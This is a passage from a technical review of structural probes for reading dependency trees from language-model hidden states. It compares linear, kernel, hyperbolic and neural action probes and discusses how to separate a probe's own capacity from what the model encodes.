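Sun and colleagues found that the largest activation in LLaMA2-13B, a larger model with the same first-token pattern, averages −1,277.5 across inputs, with a standard deviation of 14.6. A linear probe, like the 2021 RBF kernel, subtracts one word's vector from the other's, which cancels nearly all of this value because both words share it. Pal and Pawar's probes apply their function before subtracting. Even if B multiplies the activation by 0.01, it adds about −12.8 to a coordinate. With σ = 1, the exponential of that is practically 0 and its tanh is practically −1 for every word. If this happens in most coordinates, all the words end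 up at nearly the same point, and rounding error or word order determines the spanning tree.

Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on Pal and Pawar's probes. The explanation would be weaker for GPT-2's last layer, because Sun and colleagues found that massive activations start to shrink in the last few layers.

The underlying weakness extends beyond GPT-2. Adding the same vector to every hidden state changes nothing for a linear probe, but it can change all the distances of a probe that applies a non-linear function to each word separately, because that function is fixed around zero. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that a principled family of non-linear probes should stay the same when someone rotates, stretches or shifts the model's space, and it treats dependence on such changes as a reason to reject a probe design. In Pal and Pawar's formulas, the matrix B can absorb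 a rotation or a stretch, but there is no bias term (a trainable vector added to Bh) to absorb a shift.

A trainable bias would add one number for each row of B. Researchers could instead standardise the hidden states first, as Chen and Chin do for their linear probes, which puts the average of each coordinate at zero. But the average may not be the best place for the bend, so a trainable bias is safer. It would also let researchers check whether the 3-point gain on BERT-base depends on where zero lies.

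## Do hyperbolic and neural-network probes recover more of the tree?

For a given matrix B, a non-linear probe can build a different tree than the linear probe does only if it changes the order of the distances. The 2021 RBF kernel can't change that order, but a probe that measures distance in hyperbolic space can, and so can a small neural network that takes two hidden states and predicts whether the words are linked.

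### Why hyperbolic space suits trees

Hyperbolic space is curved and has much more room far from the centre than flat space. In a flat plane, a circle of radius r has a circumference of 2πr. In the hyperbolic plane with the standard curvature of −1, the circumference is 2π sinh r, which grows exponentially. At radius 9, the circumference is about 57 units in the flat plane and about 25,000 in the hyperbolic plane.

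Trees grow in a similar way. If every node has two children, the number of nodes doubles at each level, from 2 at depth 1 to 512 at depth 9. On a flat plane with edges of equal length, the deeper levels soon get crowded, while the hyperbolic plane has room for all of them.

Chen, Fu and colleagues built a probe on this idea in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021). They argue that flat space is intrinsically poor at representing trees, which is true if unsquared distance has to match tree distance. But their probe, like the linear one, squares its distances, which reduces the extra room that hyperbolic space provides. A word at depth 9 should then be at radius 3, where a circle is 63 units long in hyperbolic space and 19 in flat space. Coenen and colleagues' perpendicular construction also shows that squared distance in flat space can fit any tree exactly if there are enough dimensions.

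Curvature can save dimensions, although a probe can represent a tree without it. In the perpendicular construction, words in different branches below the root are at right angles as seen from the root. In hyperbolic space, the angle that gives the correct squared distance is 82 degrees for two such words at depth 1 and 48 degrees for two at depth 9. Narrower angles let more branches fit into the same number of dimensions, so the saving is greatest for deep trees.

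### The Poincaré probe

Chen and colleagues use the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which every point is inside a ball of radius 1. Their probe multiplies a hidden state by a matrix P with 64 rows, moves the result into the ball with a function called the exponential map, and applies a second matrix, Q. They note that Q is redundant in theory and that they added it to keep training numerically stable. If we write B for the product QP, the position of a word is:

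q = tanh(‖Bh‖) · Bh / ‖Bh‖

The vector Bh keeps its direction, and its length is squeezed to less than 1. The distance between two positions x and y in the ball is:

d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)))

(Chen and colleagues write this in an equivalent form.) The two factors in the denominator shrink towards 0 at the edge of the ball, so the same Euclidean gap gives a larger hyperbolic distance there. Along a line from the centre, consecutive points at 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.93 are about 1.1 apart in hyperbolic distance.

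The training loss is the linear probe's, with the square of this distance in place of the flat one.

Here is a case in which the curved distance changes the tree. In "Cats often chase mice", put "chase" at the centre. Let B give "Cats" and "mice" vectors of length 0.5, with an angle of 55 degrees between them. Both words land at radius 0.46 in the ball, which is a distance of 1 from the centre. The linear column uses the same vectors, scaled so that the two true edges are also 1:

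| Pair | Tree distance | Linear probe, squared | Poincaré probe, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| chase–Cats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| chase–mice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cats–mice | 2 | 0.85 | 1.08 |

The linear probe wrongly links "Cats" to "mice", while the Poincaré probe correctly links both words to the verb. Neither probe gives the correct distance between "Cats" and "mice", but the Poincaré distance is just long enough to recover the correct tree. When edges have length 1, the linear probe links two dependents to each other if they are less than 60 degrees apart, compared with 53 degrees for the Poincaré probe.

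### Scores on ELMo and BERT

Chen and colleagues used the Penn Treebank and the same layers as Hewitt and Manning:

| Vectors | UUAS, linear | UUAS, Poincaré | DSpr, linear | DSpr, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, before any context | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Word positions only | 48.9 | 45.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
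| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The Poincaré probe scores higher on both UUAS and DSpr wherever the vectors contain context, whereas the RBF kernel improved only UUAS. For BERT-base, the Poincaré probe's gain would be about 1,800 edges on the test set, far too many to attribute to the choice of sentences.

The linear scores are identical to those Hewitt and Manning published, which came from square matrices. The table therefore compares a 768-dimensional linear probe on BERT-base with a 64-dimensional Poincaré probe, which has about a tenth as many parameters. Chen and colleagues also plotted both probes at equal numbers of dimensions. The Poincaré probe scored higher, most clearly at low dimensions, as the argument about angles predicts. That argument explains less of the lead at 64 dimensions, where flat space has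 enough room for the tree of almost any newspaper sentence.

The Poincaré probe's gains are about the same size as the kernel's in English, but the linear probe it improves on was already much more accurate. White and colleagues probed the last layer of multilingual BERT, where the linear probe missed 42% of the edges, and their kernel recovered about a ninth of those. At layer 16 of BERT-large, the linear probe missed only 18%, and the Poincaré probe recovered nearly a quarter of them. The treebanks, models and layers all differ, so these results don't show which probe is better. They do suggest that the Poincaré probe's gain isn't limited to layers where the linear probe does badly. Nobody has checked whether the same is true of the RBF probes.

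### How much of the gain comes from curvature?

The depth scores are a reason for caution, because curvature can't make any difference to the depth task. Chen and colleagues' depth probe matches a word's depth to its squared distance from the centre of the ball. By the formulas above, that distance is exactly 2‖Bh‖, so its square is ‖2Bh‖². This is the ordinary linear depth probe with the matrix 2B, trained with the same loss.

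Yet the Poincaré probe found the root in 91.3% of sentences for BERT-base, against 88.0% for the linear probe, and in 91.7% against 90.1% for layer 16 of BERT-large. On ELMo's context-free vectors, its depth correlation was lower, at 0.49 against 0.56. These differences must come from something other than geometry. The obvious candidates are the smaller number of dimensions, the split of the matrix into P and Q, and other details of training. Any of these could also account for part of the gain in UUAS.

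Chen and colleagues' best evidence that curvature matters for the distance task comes from a test in which they varied only the probe's curvature, which makes it a fairer comparison than the main table. Scores were highest at a curvature of about −1 and approached the linear probe's as the curvature went to 0.

If curvature is responsible, the non-linearity is still modest, because the words' positions still depend on a linear projection of the hidden states and only the rule for measuring distance is curved. It would mean that BERT packs deep branches more tightly than the linear probe's right angles allow. Researchers could check this by measuring whether the angles between branches in a trained linear probe narrow with depth. Chen and colleagues write that they cannot conclude that BERT's syntactic subspace is hyperbolic.

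### Deep trees, long edges and vectors without syntax

The Poincaré probe's lead was larger for longer sentences, which tend to have deeper trees. It was also better at finding the types of edge that are longest on average, and the lengths of its predicted edges matched the gold distribution more closely. Chen and colleagues' charts therefore suggest that the probe's four-point gain in UUAS did not come from articles and adjectives alone, as it could have.

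They also wanted to show that their probe was not simply a better parser. They thought a good probe should score high on vectors that contain syntax and low on vectors that don't. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues use the same standard in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023). The Poincaré probe meets this standard on the two baselines in the table, where it scores slightly below the linear probe.

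The baselines are easy to beat, though, because neither contains both the words and their order. Hewitt and Manning's untrained contextual layer contains both, so it would have been a harder test, but Chen and colleagues report no Poincaré score for it.

Another of their experiments bears on this. They added a GRU, a recurrent layer that reads the words in order, to both probes. These are the UUAS scores, with each probe trained on distance and depth at once:

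| Vectors | Linear | Poincaré | Linear with GRU | Poincaré with GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, before any context | 20.1 | 19.3 | 68.4 | 74.1 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 73.8 | 78.2 | 79.3 | 86.8 |

Chen and colleagues show that both probes learn to parse when given a GRU, since they reach around 70% on vectors that contain no syntax. The hyperbolic probe scores 5.7 points higher than the other on these vectors, possibly because a hyperbolic output is easier to train towards a tree, whatever the input. This advantage disappears on ELMo's first layer, so the evidence is mixed.

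### Why unfinished sentences need a different probe

A GPT model predicts each new word from an unfinished sentence. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy et al., 2022) examines what tree, if any, the model has built by that point.

They first tested the linear structural probe on complete sentences. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, reached a DSpr of 0.85, the same as BERT-base, despite having over ten times as many parameters. They then looked at sentences beginning "Even though the band left the party". Here "the party" looks like the object of "left", and the probe links the two. If the next word is "went", "the party" is instead the subject of a new clause.

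A left-to-right model such as GPT-2 can't change the vectors of earlier words, but it can revise the tree by placing the next word's vector closer to one of them. Here, the vector for "went" is closer to "party" than the vector for "left" is, so the spanning tree replaces the link between "left" and "party" with one between "went" and "party".

The spanning tree always connects every word, so in an unfinished sentence it adds false links when a word's head hasn't appeared yet. After "Cats often", both words depend on "chase", which comes next, but the only spanning tree of two words links them to each other. The method also gives a single tree, even though the beginning of a sentence may fit several.

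Eisape and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from incremental parsing. The parser keeps a stack of partial trees, each represented by its top word. At each step it either reads the next word or links the two most recent items on the stack, in one direction or the other. For "Cats often chase mice" (leaving out the marker for the root):

| Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Read "Cats" | Cats |
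| Read "often" | Cats, often |
| Read "chase" | Cats, often, chase |
| Make "chase" the head of "often" | Cats, chase |
| Make "chase" the head of "Cats" | chase |
| Read "mice" | chase, mice |
| Make "chase" the head of "mice" | chase |

After "Cats often", the stack holds two separate words with no false link between them. The probe assigns a probability to each possible action, so it can also represent several readings at once.

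### Geometry or a neural network?

Eisape and colleagues trained three versions on the Penn Treebank, using hidden states from GPT-2.

The geometric action probe uses the linear probe's matrix B. It computes the distance d_B between the two most recent items on the stack, and the probability of reading another word is:

P(read) = σ((d_B − τ) / β)

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, τ is a threshold and β sets how sharp it is. With τ = 1.5 and β = 0.25, a distance of 1 gives an 88% chance of a link and a distance of 2 gives 12%. The probe then compares the two words' predicted depths and favours the shallower one as the head. (The printed formulas have the depths the other way round, but the accompanying text describes this version.)

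The MLP action probe replaces the distance with a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network. It joins the two hidden states into one long vector, passes it through the network, and turns the output into three probabilities:

P(a) ∝ exp(e_a · MLP([h₁, h₂]) + b_a)

Each action a has its own trained vector e_a and constant b_a. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers per hidden state, so three layers of that width would have about 2.4 million weights, four times as many as a square B.

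The no-stack action probe uses a recurrent network to summarise the actions so far. An attention step then uses this summary to pick out information from all the hidden states up to that point, instead of using particular words on the stack.

Eisape and colleagues measured how well each probe predicted the next action, and how many heads it got right when a search over the ten best partial parses built a full tree. The MLP probe beat the geometric one on both. The no-stack probe predicted single actions best but built worse trees than the MLP probe. They plot these scores without giving the numbers, and they count directed links, so the gains can't be compared with the Poincaré probe's. They conclude that GPT-2's syntax may be "stack-based but not necessarily geometry-based".

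The comparison between the MLP and geometric probes comes close to one that could show non-linear encoding, since both learn the same task from the same data. One gap is that the MLP is larger and can learn rules of grammar, such as that an article usually attaches to a noun. The study has no untrained model as a baseline for how well the MLP could do with such rules alone.

The other gap lies in the parsing method. Once the parser has attached a word to a head on its left, the word leaves the stack and can't receive any more dependents. In "Cats chase mice in barns", if "in barns" describes the mice, the parser must wait before linking "mice" to "chase", even though they are one edge apart. The geometric probe favours the link because the distance is short. The MLP probe can learn which kinds of word are likely to have more dependents to come. Part of its lead may therefore come from a task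 that distance alone can't solve, however the model stores its trees. A linear classifier on the same pairs of hidden states would have helped separate these explanations.

Other evidence does favour the MLP probe. Eisape and colleagues used each probe to edit GPT-2's hidden states towards one reading of an ambiguous sentence, then checked whether the model's predictions changed to match. Only edits made with the MLP probe had the expected effect. At layer 2 of the small model, they made continuations that fit the chosen reading more likely by 3 nats on average, a factor of about 20 (the paper says 8). Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms.

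### Does a model keep two readings open?

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, trained MLP action probes on Pythia-70m, a left-to-right model with 70 million parameters. They used two kinds of ambiguous beginning, with 24 sentences of each:

- "After the politician signed the bill": the bill may be what he signed, or the subject of the next clause ("was...").
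- "The guitarist knew the song": the song may be what he knew, or the subject of a clause about it ("was too long").

The probe should link the noun to the verb if the noun is the verb's object, but not if it starts a new clause. On average, the probes favoured a link for the first kind of sentence and no link for the second, which matches the model's next-word predictions. They also gave the other reading moderate probability at every layer except the last, where they worked poorly. Hanna and Mueller take this as evidence that the model represents both readings at once.

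The formula never gives any action exactly zero probability, so each reading always gets some. Hanna and Mueller also ran the probes on unambiguous versions, with "rejected" or "arrived" in place of "signed". The probes mostly favored the right reading but still gave some probability to the one that the verb rules out. Because this happens even on unambiguous sentences, a split in probability on ambiguous ones is weak evidence that the model maintains both readings. It would be more convincing to show how much more probability the second reading gets when the sentence is ambiguous.

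The study's stronger evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. Some features respond to subjects and others to objects. On ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features for each reading were active. Raising the subject features, switching off the object features and changing features that mark clauses together reversed the model's preference in the "signed the bill" sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

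In layers 3 and 4, between 35% and 45% of the features that mattered for the model's predictions were also among the most important for the probe; by chance, almost none would be. The probes evidently pick up some of the information that the model uses, even if their probabilities are a poor measure of the model's uncertainty.

### Non-linear probes on current models

No published study seems to have compared an RBF probe with a linear one on a language model from 2024 or later, or to have used a hyperbolic probe to read dependency trees from such a model. The newer work uses linear maps. Chen and Chin apply linear probes to all 13 of their models, and the three syntax probes in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* are also linear. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) uses Hewitt and Manning's design on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. *H-Probes*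 (2026) looks for trees in reasoning tasks, using a linear projection and Euclidean distance.

Most research on hyperbolic geometry in language models is about building or fine-tuning models in curved space. The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025) covers this work, which doesn't tell us how an ordinary model arranges its syntax.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, study ordinary models by taking four tokens at a time and testing whether the distances between their hidden states could come from a tree. They use no gold trees, so a tree-like result may have nothing to do with syntax. They report that the hidden states of ten Llama and Qwen-family models are least tree-like in the middle layers and more tree-like in the last layers. But many of their values are close to 1, and their formula can't give more than 0.5,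 so the figures need correcting before anyone relies on them.

The Poincaré probe is worth trying on newer models. Diego-Simón and colleagues found in 2025 that linear probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large become less accurate as links get longer and deeper. For links whose head is ten levels below the root, the trained probe did about as well as raw distances between hidden states. The researchers suggest trying non-Euclidean probes next. Their 80,000 controlled sentences, with up to three levels of nesting, would suit the test. If these models pack deep branches tightly, a Poincaré probe should lose less accuracy with depth than a linear probe with the same number of dimensions and the same training.

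## How can a probe's own capacity be told apart from the model's knowledge?

If a Poincaré probe or a small neural network recovered more edges than the linear probe on a current model, the extra edges could come from the model's hidden states, or the probe could have learned from the gold trees in its training data how to work them out. Researchers disagree about how to tell these explanations apart, and some doubt that the distinction makes sense.

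### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes on a control task, which the language model can't have learned. For part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. If "cats" gets the adverb tag, every "cats" in the treebank counts as an adverb. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

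They did the same for dependency edges, where the probe picks a head for each word separately. The control version randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

The table gives their results, as percentages, on ELMo's first contextual layer. The linear probe is one matrix, the bilinear probe scores a pair of words as h_jᵀAh_i, and each hidden layer of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) has 1,000 units.

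| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Heads | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Heads | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

In part-of-speech tagging, the MLP beats the linear probe by only a tenth of a point and memorises far more random tags, so its lead is poor evidence about what ELMo encodes. The MLPs have a larger lead in predicting syntactic heads, and Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that "some information about syntactic trees is not available to a bilinear function", which would support non-linear encoding. But when they chose each probe's settings with the control task in mind, the bilinear probe reached 91.0% and the one-layer MLP 90.5%. The two-layer MLP stayed ahead at 92.8%, but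 it also reached 89.8% on random labels.

A probe's accuracy on a control task, where the labels are random, depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that prompts the language model, and it scored 74.48% on random tags. It would rank as the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The conflict probably comes from the assumption that hidden states contribute nothing to a control task. They do contribute, because they encode word identity, and some layers encode it more clearly than others.

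### Why this control does not fit trees

White and colleagues did not report selectivity for their kernels. They explain in a footnote that control tasks work on word types, while reconstructing a tree involves whole sentences.

Suppose the random rules for the sentence "Cats near dogs sleep" attach "Cats" to the last word, "near" to itself, "dogs" to the first word and "sleep" to the last. This links "Cats" to "sleep" and "dogs" to "Cats", but no path connects "near" to any other word. A structural probe therefore has no tree distance to train on for pairs that include "near".

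The footnote is right about the existing control, but one can design others. For example, give every word in the vocabulary a random number, and link the words of each sentence in a chain from the lowest number to the highest. If "dogs" gets 2, "Cats" 5, "sleep" 7 and "near" 9, the tree is dogs–Cats–sleep–near. This is always a tree, and a probe can learn it only by memorising words. (Real trees branch, so it is still an imperfect match.)

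A different control would suit the shortcut that matters most for trees, that neighbouring words are usually linked. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem with probes on a model's written-out reasoning, where the right label depends partly on a hidden state's position. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The equivalent for trees would give each sentence the gold tree of another sentence of the same length. A probe trained on these swapped trees could still learn the usual patterns of position, so any higher score on the real trees would have to come from the words and their context.

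The original method is still used for word labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied it to part-of-speech tags, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probes in general.

### The case for the best-scoring probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

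I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is a linguistic property, such as a word's grammatical label, and R is the hidden state. H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. If a probe assigns probabilities to labels, its cross-entropy estimates H(T | R) and is, on average, never too low. A weak probe therefore underestimates the information about T in the hidden states, and a better probe underestimates it less. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a probe that finds the structure in the hidden states.

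The same framework leads to an awkward result. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a sentence S can add information about T, so:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence alone, so they hold no more information about syntax than the sentence does. If different sentences always get different vectors, the hidden states hold exactly as much, because one could recover the sentence from its vectors. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption. There are only countably many sentences, and the space of vectors is continuous, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to get identical vectors.

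The two quantities are therefore equal, whether or not BERT has been trained. An untrained transformer that gives every sentence different vectors holds exactly as much information about syntax as a trained one. A perfect probe would get the same score on both, and that score would measure how far the words of a sentence determine its tree, not anything about the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and call the search for syntax in hidden states "nonsensical" under their definition. Their argument justifies using the best probe, but it also removes most people's reason for probing.

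Real probes can miss information that a model's vectors contain. For English dependency labels, the uncertainty is 4.48 bits. It falls to 0.45 bits with multilingual BERT's vectors and to 1.00 with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The difference between them is 12% of the total, the largest in the eleven languages tested. For part-of-speech tags, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven. In theory BERT can't do worse, since its vectors also identify the word, but the probes had too little data to learn how to extract everything. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field should define how easy information is to extract instead of asking how much is present.

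They also object to penalising memorisation, arguing that remembering words is part of knowing a language and that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters. However, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two camps' baselines are equivalent ways to control a probe, whether they randomise the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, or the representations.

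### Description length

One way to define ease of extraction is to take the probe's size into account. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine two people who both have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A good probe predicts most labels, which leaves little to send. But the receiver also needs the probe, and a probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary facts takes many bits to send.

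They measure the total in two ways. The variational code pays for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(y_i | h_i)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights. It measures how far training has moved their distribution from α, which the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand, to β. The second term is the number of bits needed to send the labels y_i given the hidden states h_i. The online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits a small block of labels, both sides train the same probe on it, and the sender uses that probe to compress the next block. They repeat this with more data each time, so a probe that learns from few examples gets a short code.

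Voita and Titov tried this on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task with a two-layer MLP. On ELMo's context-free vectors, the MLP was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which is the wrong order. The variational code gave the correct order, since it was shorter for the real tags (163 kilobits) than for the random ones (267 kilobits).

They also compared ELMo with a copy whose contextual layers had random weights. For dependency labels, first-layer accuracy was 94.0% with trained weights and 90.3% with random ones. The difference was clearer in the length of the online code, which was 74 kilobits with trained weights and 106 kilobits, over 40% longer, with random ones.

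Description length still depends on the researcher's choices. The variational code depends on α, and someone could pick an α that favours a particular probe. The online code avoids this problem but still requires a choice of probe and training method. Researchers have kept using the approach, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

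### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) report a probe's accuracy and complexity separately, arguing that a researcher can game either measure alone. Maximising accuracy alone is just ordinary parsing research. If only the simplest probes count, vectors that only identify the word do best at part-of-speech tagging, because many words nearly always have the same tag.

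One method is to train probes of many sizes and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto hypervolume summarises the plot as one number, here the area under the frontier over a fixed range of complexity. Vectors score well if even simple probes are accurate on them.

The method needs a measure of the probe's complexity. For linear probes, this is the rank of the matrix or its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. For dependency parsing, it is the number of heads the probe can memorise when retrained on heads shuffled within each sentence. Unlike a control task, this test scores the probe on its own training data, and the same word can have different random heads in different sentences. The test needs no rules about word types, but as with a control task, the random heads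 don't generally form trees.

The probe is a standard neural parser without the layer that reads context, so any context has to come from the vectors. These are the hypervolumes:

| Vectors | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (multilingual) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| One random vector per word | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

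BERT is well ahead of fastText at predicting whole trees in English, whereas it had little or no lead on tagging and edge labelling. Pimentel and colleagues take this as a reason to probe for whole trees. In Marathi, whose treebank has only about 3,000 words for training, fastText is ahead. The comparison also lacks an untrained BERT, so some of BERT's lead may come simply from mixing information between words.

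### Information that a limited probe can use

The data-processing argument assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces that observer with one who can use only a chosen family of functions, V. The remaining uncertainty is then the best that any member of the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | R) = inf_{f∈V} E[−log f(R)(Y)]

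I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

Here f(R)(Y) is the probability that f assigns to the correct label Y given R. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Conditional probing* that probes should not estimate mutual information, using the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but a reader without the key can learn the topic only from the plain one. Similarly, BERT can make the information in a sentence easier to use even though it adds none.

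Their method also fixes a problem with baselines. Researchers often subtract a probe's score on context-free word vectors from its score on hidden states. A model that encoded only the tags that the word itself doesn't settle would get a negative result, since most words aren't ambiguous. Conditional probing gives the word vector b to the probe both times:

Perf(b, h) − Perf(b, 0)

Conditional probing measures what the hidden state h adds to the baseline, without penalizing h for lacking information the baseline already provides. Using linear probes on ELMo's two contextual layers, Hewitt and colleagues first found 0.99 and 0.81 bits of usable information about dependency labels beyond the baseline. Conditional probing raised these estimates to 1.00 and 0.87, so the second layer had lost less information than it first seemed.

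The researcher still has to choose the family V, and Hewitt and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property. This suits structural probes, because Hewitt and Manning's claim was about one form of distance. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly non-linear encoding can hold a lot of information in total but little that a given family can use.

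### What the parameter count misses

The four kernels that White and colleagues compared have equal parameter counts, but this doesn't mean that they can produce the same trees.

Take three words whose hidden states are the single numbers −1, 0 and 1, so that B is also a single number, b. The linear probe links the middle word to both of the others, whatever b is. With the polynomial kernel (xy + 1)², the squared distance becomes:

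(x² − y²)² + 2(x − y)²

When b = 1, this gives a distance of 3 from the middle word to each of the others and 8 between the outer two, so the tree is the same. When b = 3, those distances are 99 and 72, so the spanning tree links the outer words to each other. Both probes have one parameter, but the polynomial probe can produce a tree that the linear probe can't.

A polynomial kernel with a positive constant c can produce every tree that a linear probe of the same size can, ties aside, as well as new ones. This is because, when the entries of B are small enough, the first term, which contains fourth powers, becomes negligible, and the second is twice the linear distance. The RBF kernel adds no new trees because it preserves the order of the distances.

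*Pareto Probing* distinguishes a probe's capacity, the set of functions it could represent with the right weights, from its bias, which is the tendency of training to find some of those functions rather than others. In these terms, the polynomial kernel changes both, while the RBF kernel changes only the bias and leaves the capacity for trees the same.

Extra capacity did not guarantee a better score. The polynomial probe usually scored below the linear one, even though some matrix B would have let it score at least as well when c was positive. Either training failed to find such a matrix, or the probe overfit the training sentences.

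The other measures would treat the kernels differently:

- **Usable information** depends on the best function in a family, however hard it is to find. The linear and RBF probes must tie if the rule that turns distances into probabilities may rescale them freely.
- **Accuracy against complexity** would give the same best possible tree score for both probes at every rank of B. Rank is a safer axis than the nuclear norm, because the choice of σ affects the norm.
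- **Description length** could really separate them. If the RBF probe learned good trees from fewer sentences, its online code would be shorter. Tamil, with its tiny treebank, would be a good place to check. A shorter code would still only show that the RBF kernel is a better way to train B.

White and colleagues report none of these. Computing the last would take some adaptation, because their probes output distances and a code needs probabilities.

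### How much non-linearity makes a result trivial?

A probe with enough capacity can find almost anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens with a related method, causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher replaces part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A trained, reversible function called an alignment map specifies which part of the hidden state corresponds to which variable of the algorithm. Most researchers make this map linear.

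Sutter and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different hidden states, which the data-processing argument also relies on. Pimentel is an author of both papers, but this one concludes that a result is worthless if the map is unrestricted.

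The theorem only guarantees that a suitable map exists, so they also tried to train one. The model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's one variable records the order in which the names repeat. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer non-linear map aligned almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, and even before it began, although the model only started to get the task right around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment later in training, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability.

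Alignment maps aren't probes, and a variable with two values is much simpler than a dependency tree, so these layer counts don't apply to structural probes. Sutter and colleagues also cite the kernel probes as strong evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. Given the ordering argument, the RBF result can't support that claim.

Their experiment suggests a practical limit on a probe's flexibility. A researcher can make a probe gradually more flexible and run each version on both the trained model and an untrained copy. Once the two score about the same, the probe is too powerful to show what the model learned. A probe with a fixed kernel and one matrix is probably well below that point, and a deep network trained on many gold trees may be above it. Eisape and colleagues' MLP probes and Chen and colleagues' Poincaré probe fall in between, so their lack of untrained baselines matters.

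## In which layers does the tree appear, and how is that measured?

Researchers train a separate structural probe on each layer's hidden states and compare the scores to find where in a model the tree is easiest to read. They keep the treebank, the size of B and the training settings the same, so a difference between two layers should come from the hidden states. This takes little compute. Chen and Chin probed their 13 models, 446 layers in total, in under two hours on one graphics card.

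### The peak in the middle

In 2019, Hewitt and Manning plotted both scores for every layer. Their curves for BERT peak a little past the middle, at layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base and at layers 15 and 16 of 24 in BERT-large.

Current models have curves of much the same shape. Chen and Chin plot each layer's number as a share of the model's depth, so a 16-layer Llama and a 62-layer Gemma fit on one chart. On the English Web Treebank, all 13 curves rise from the embedding layer to a plateau in the middle of the network, then decline moderately near the output. At the best layer, UUAS is between 56% and 67% and DSpr is between 0.65 and 0.76, depending on the model.

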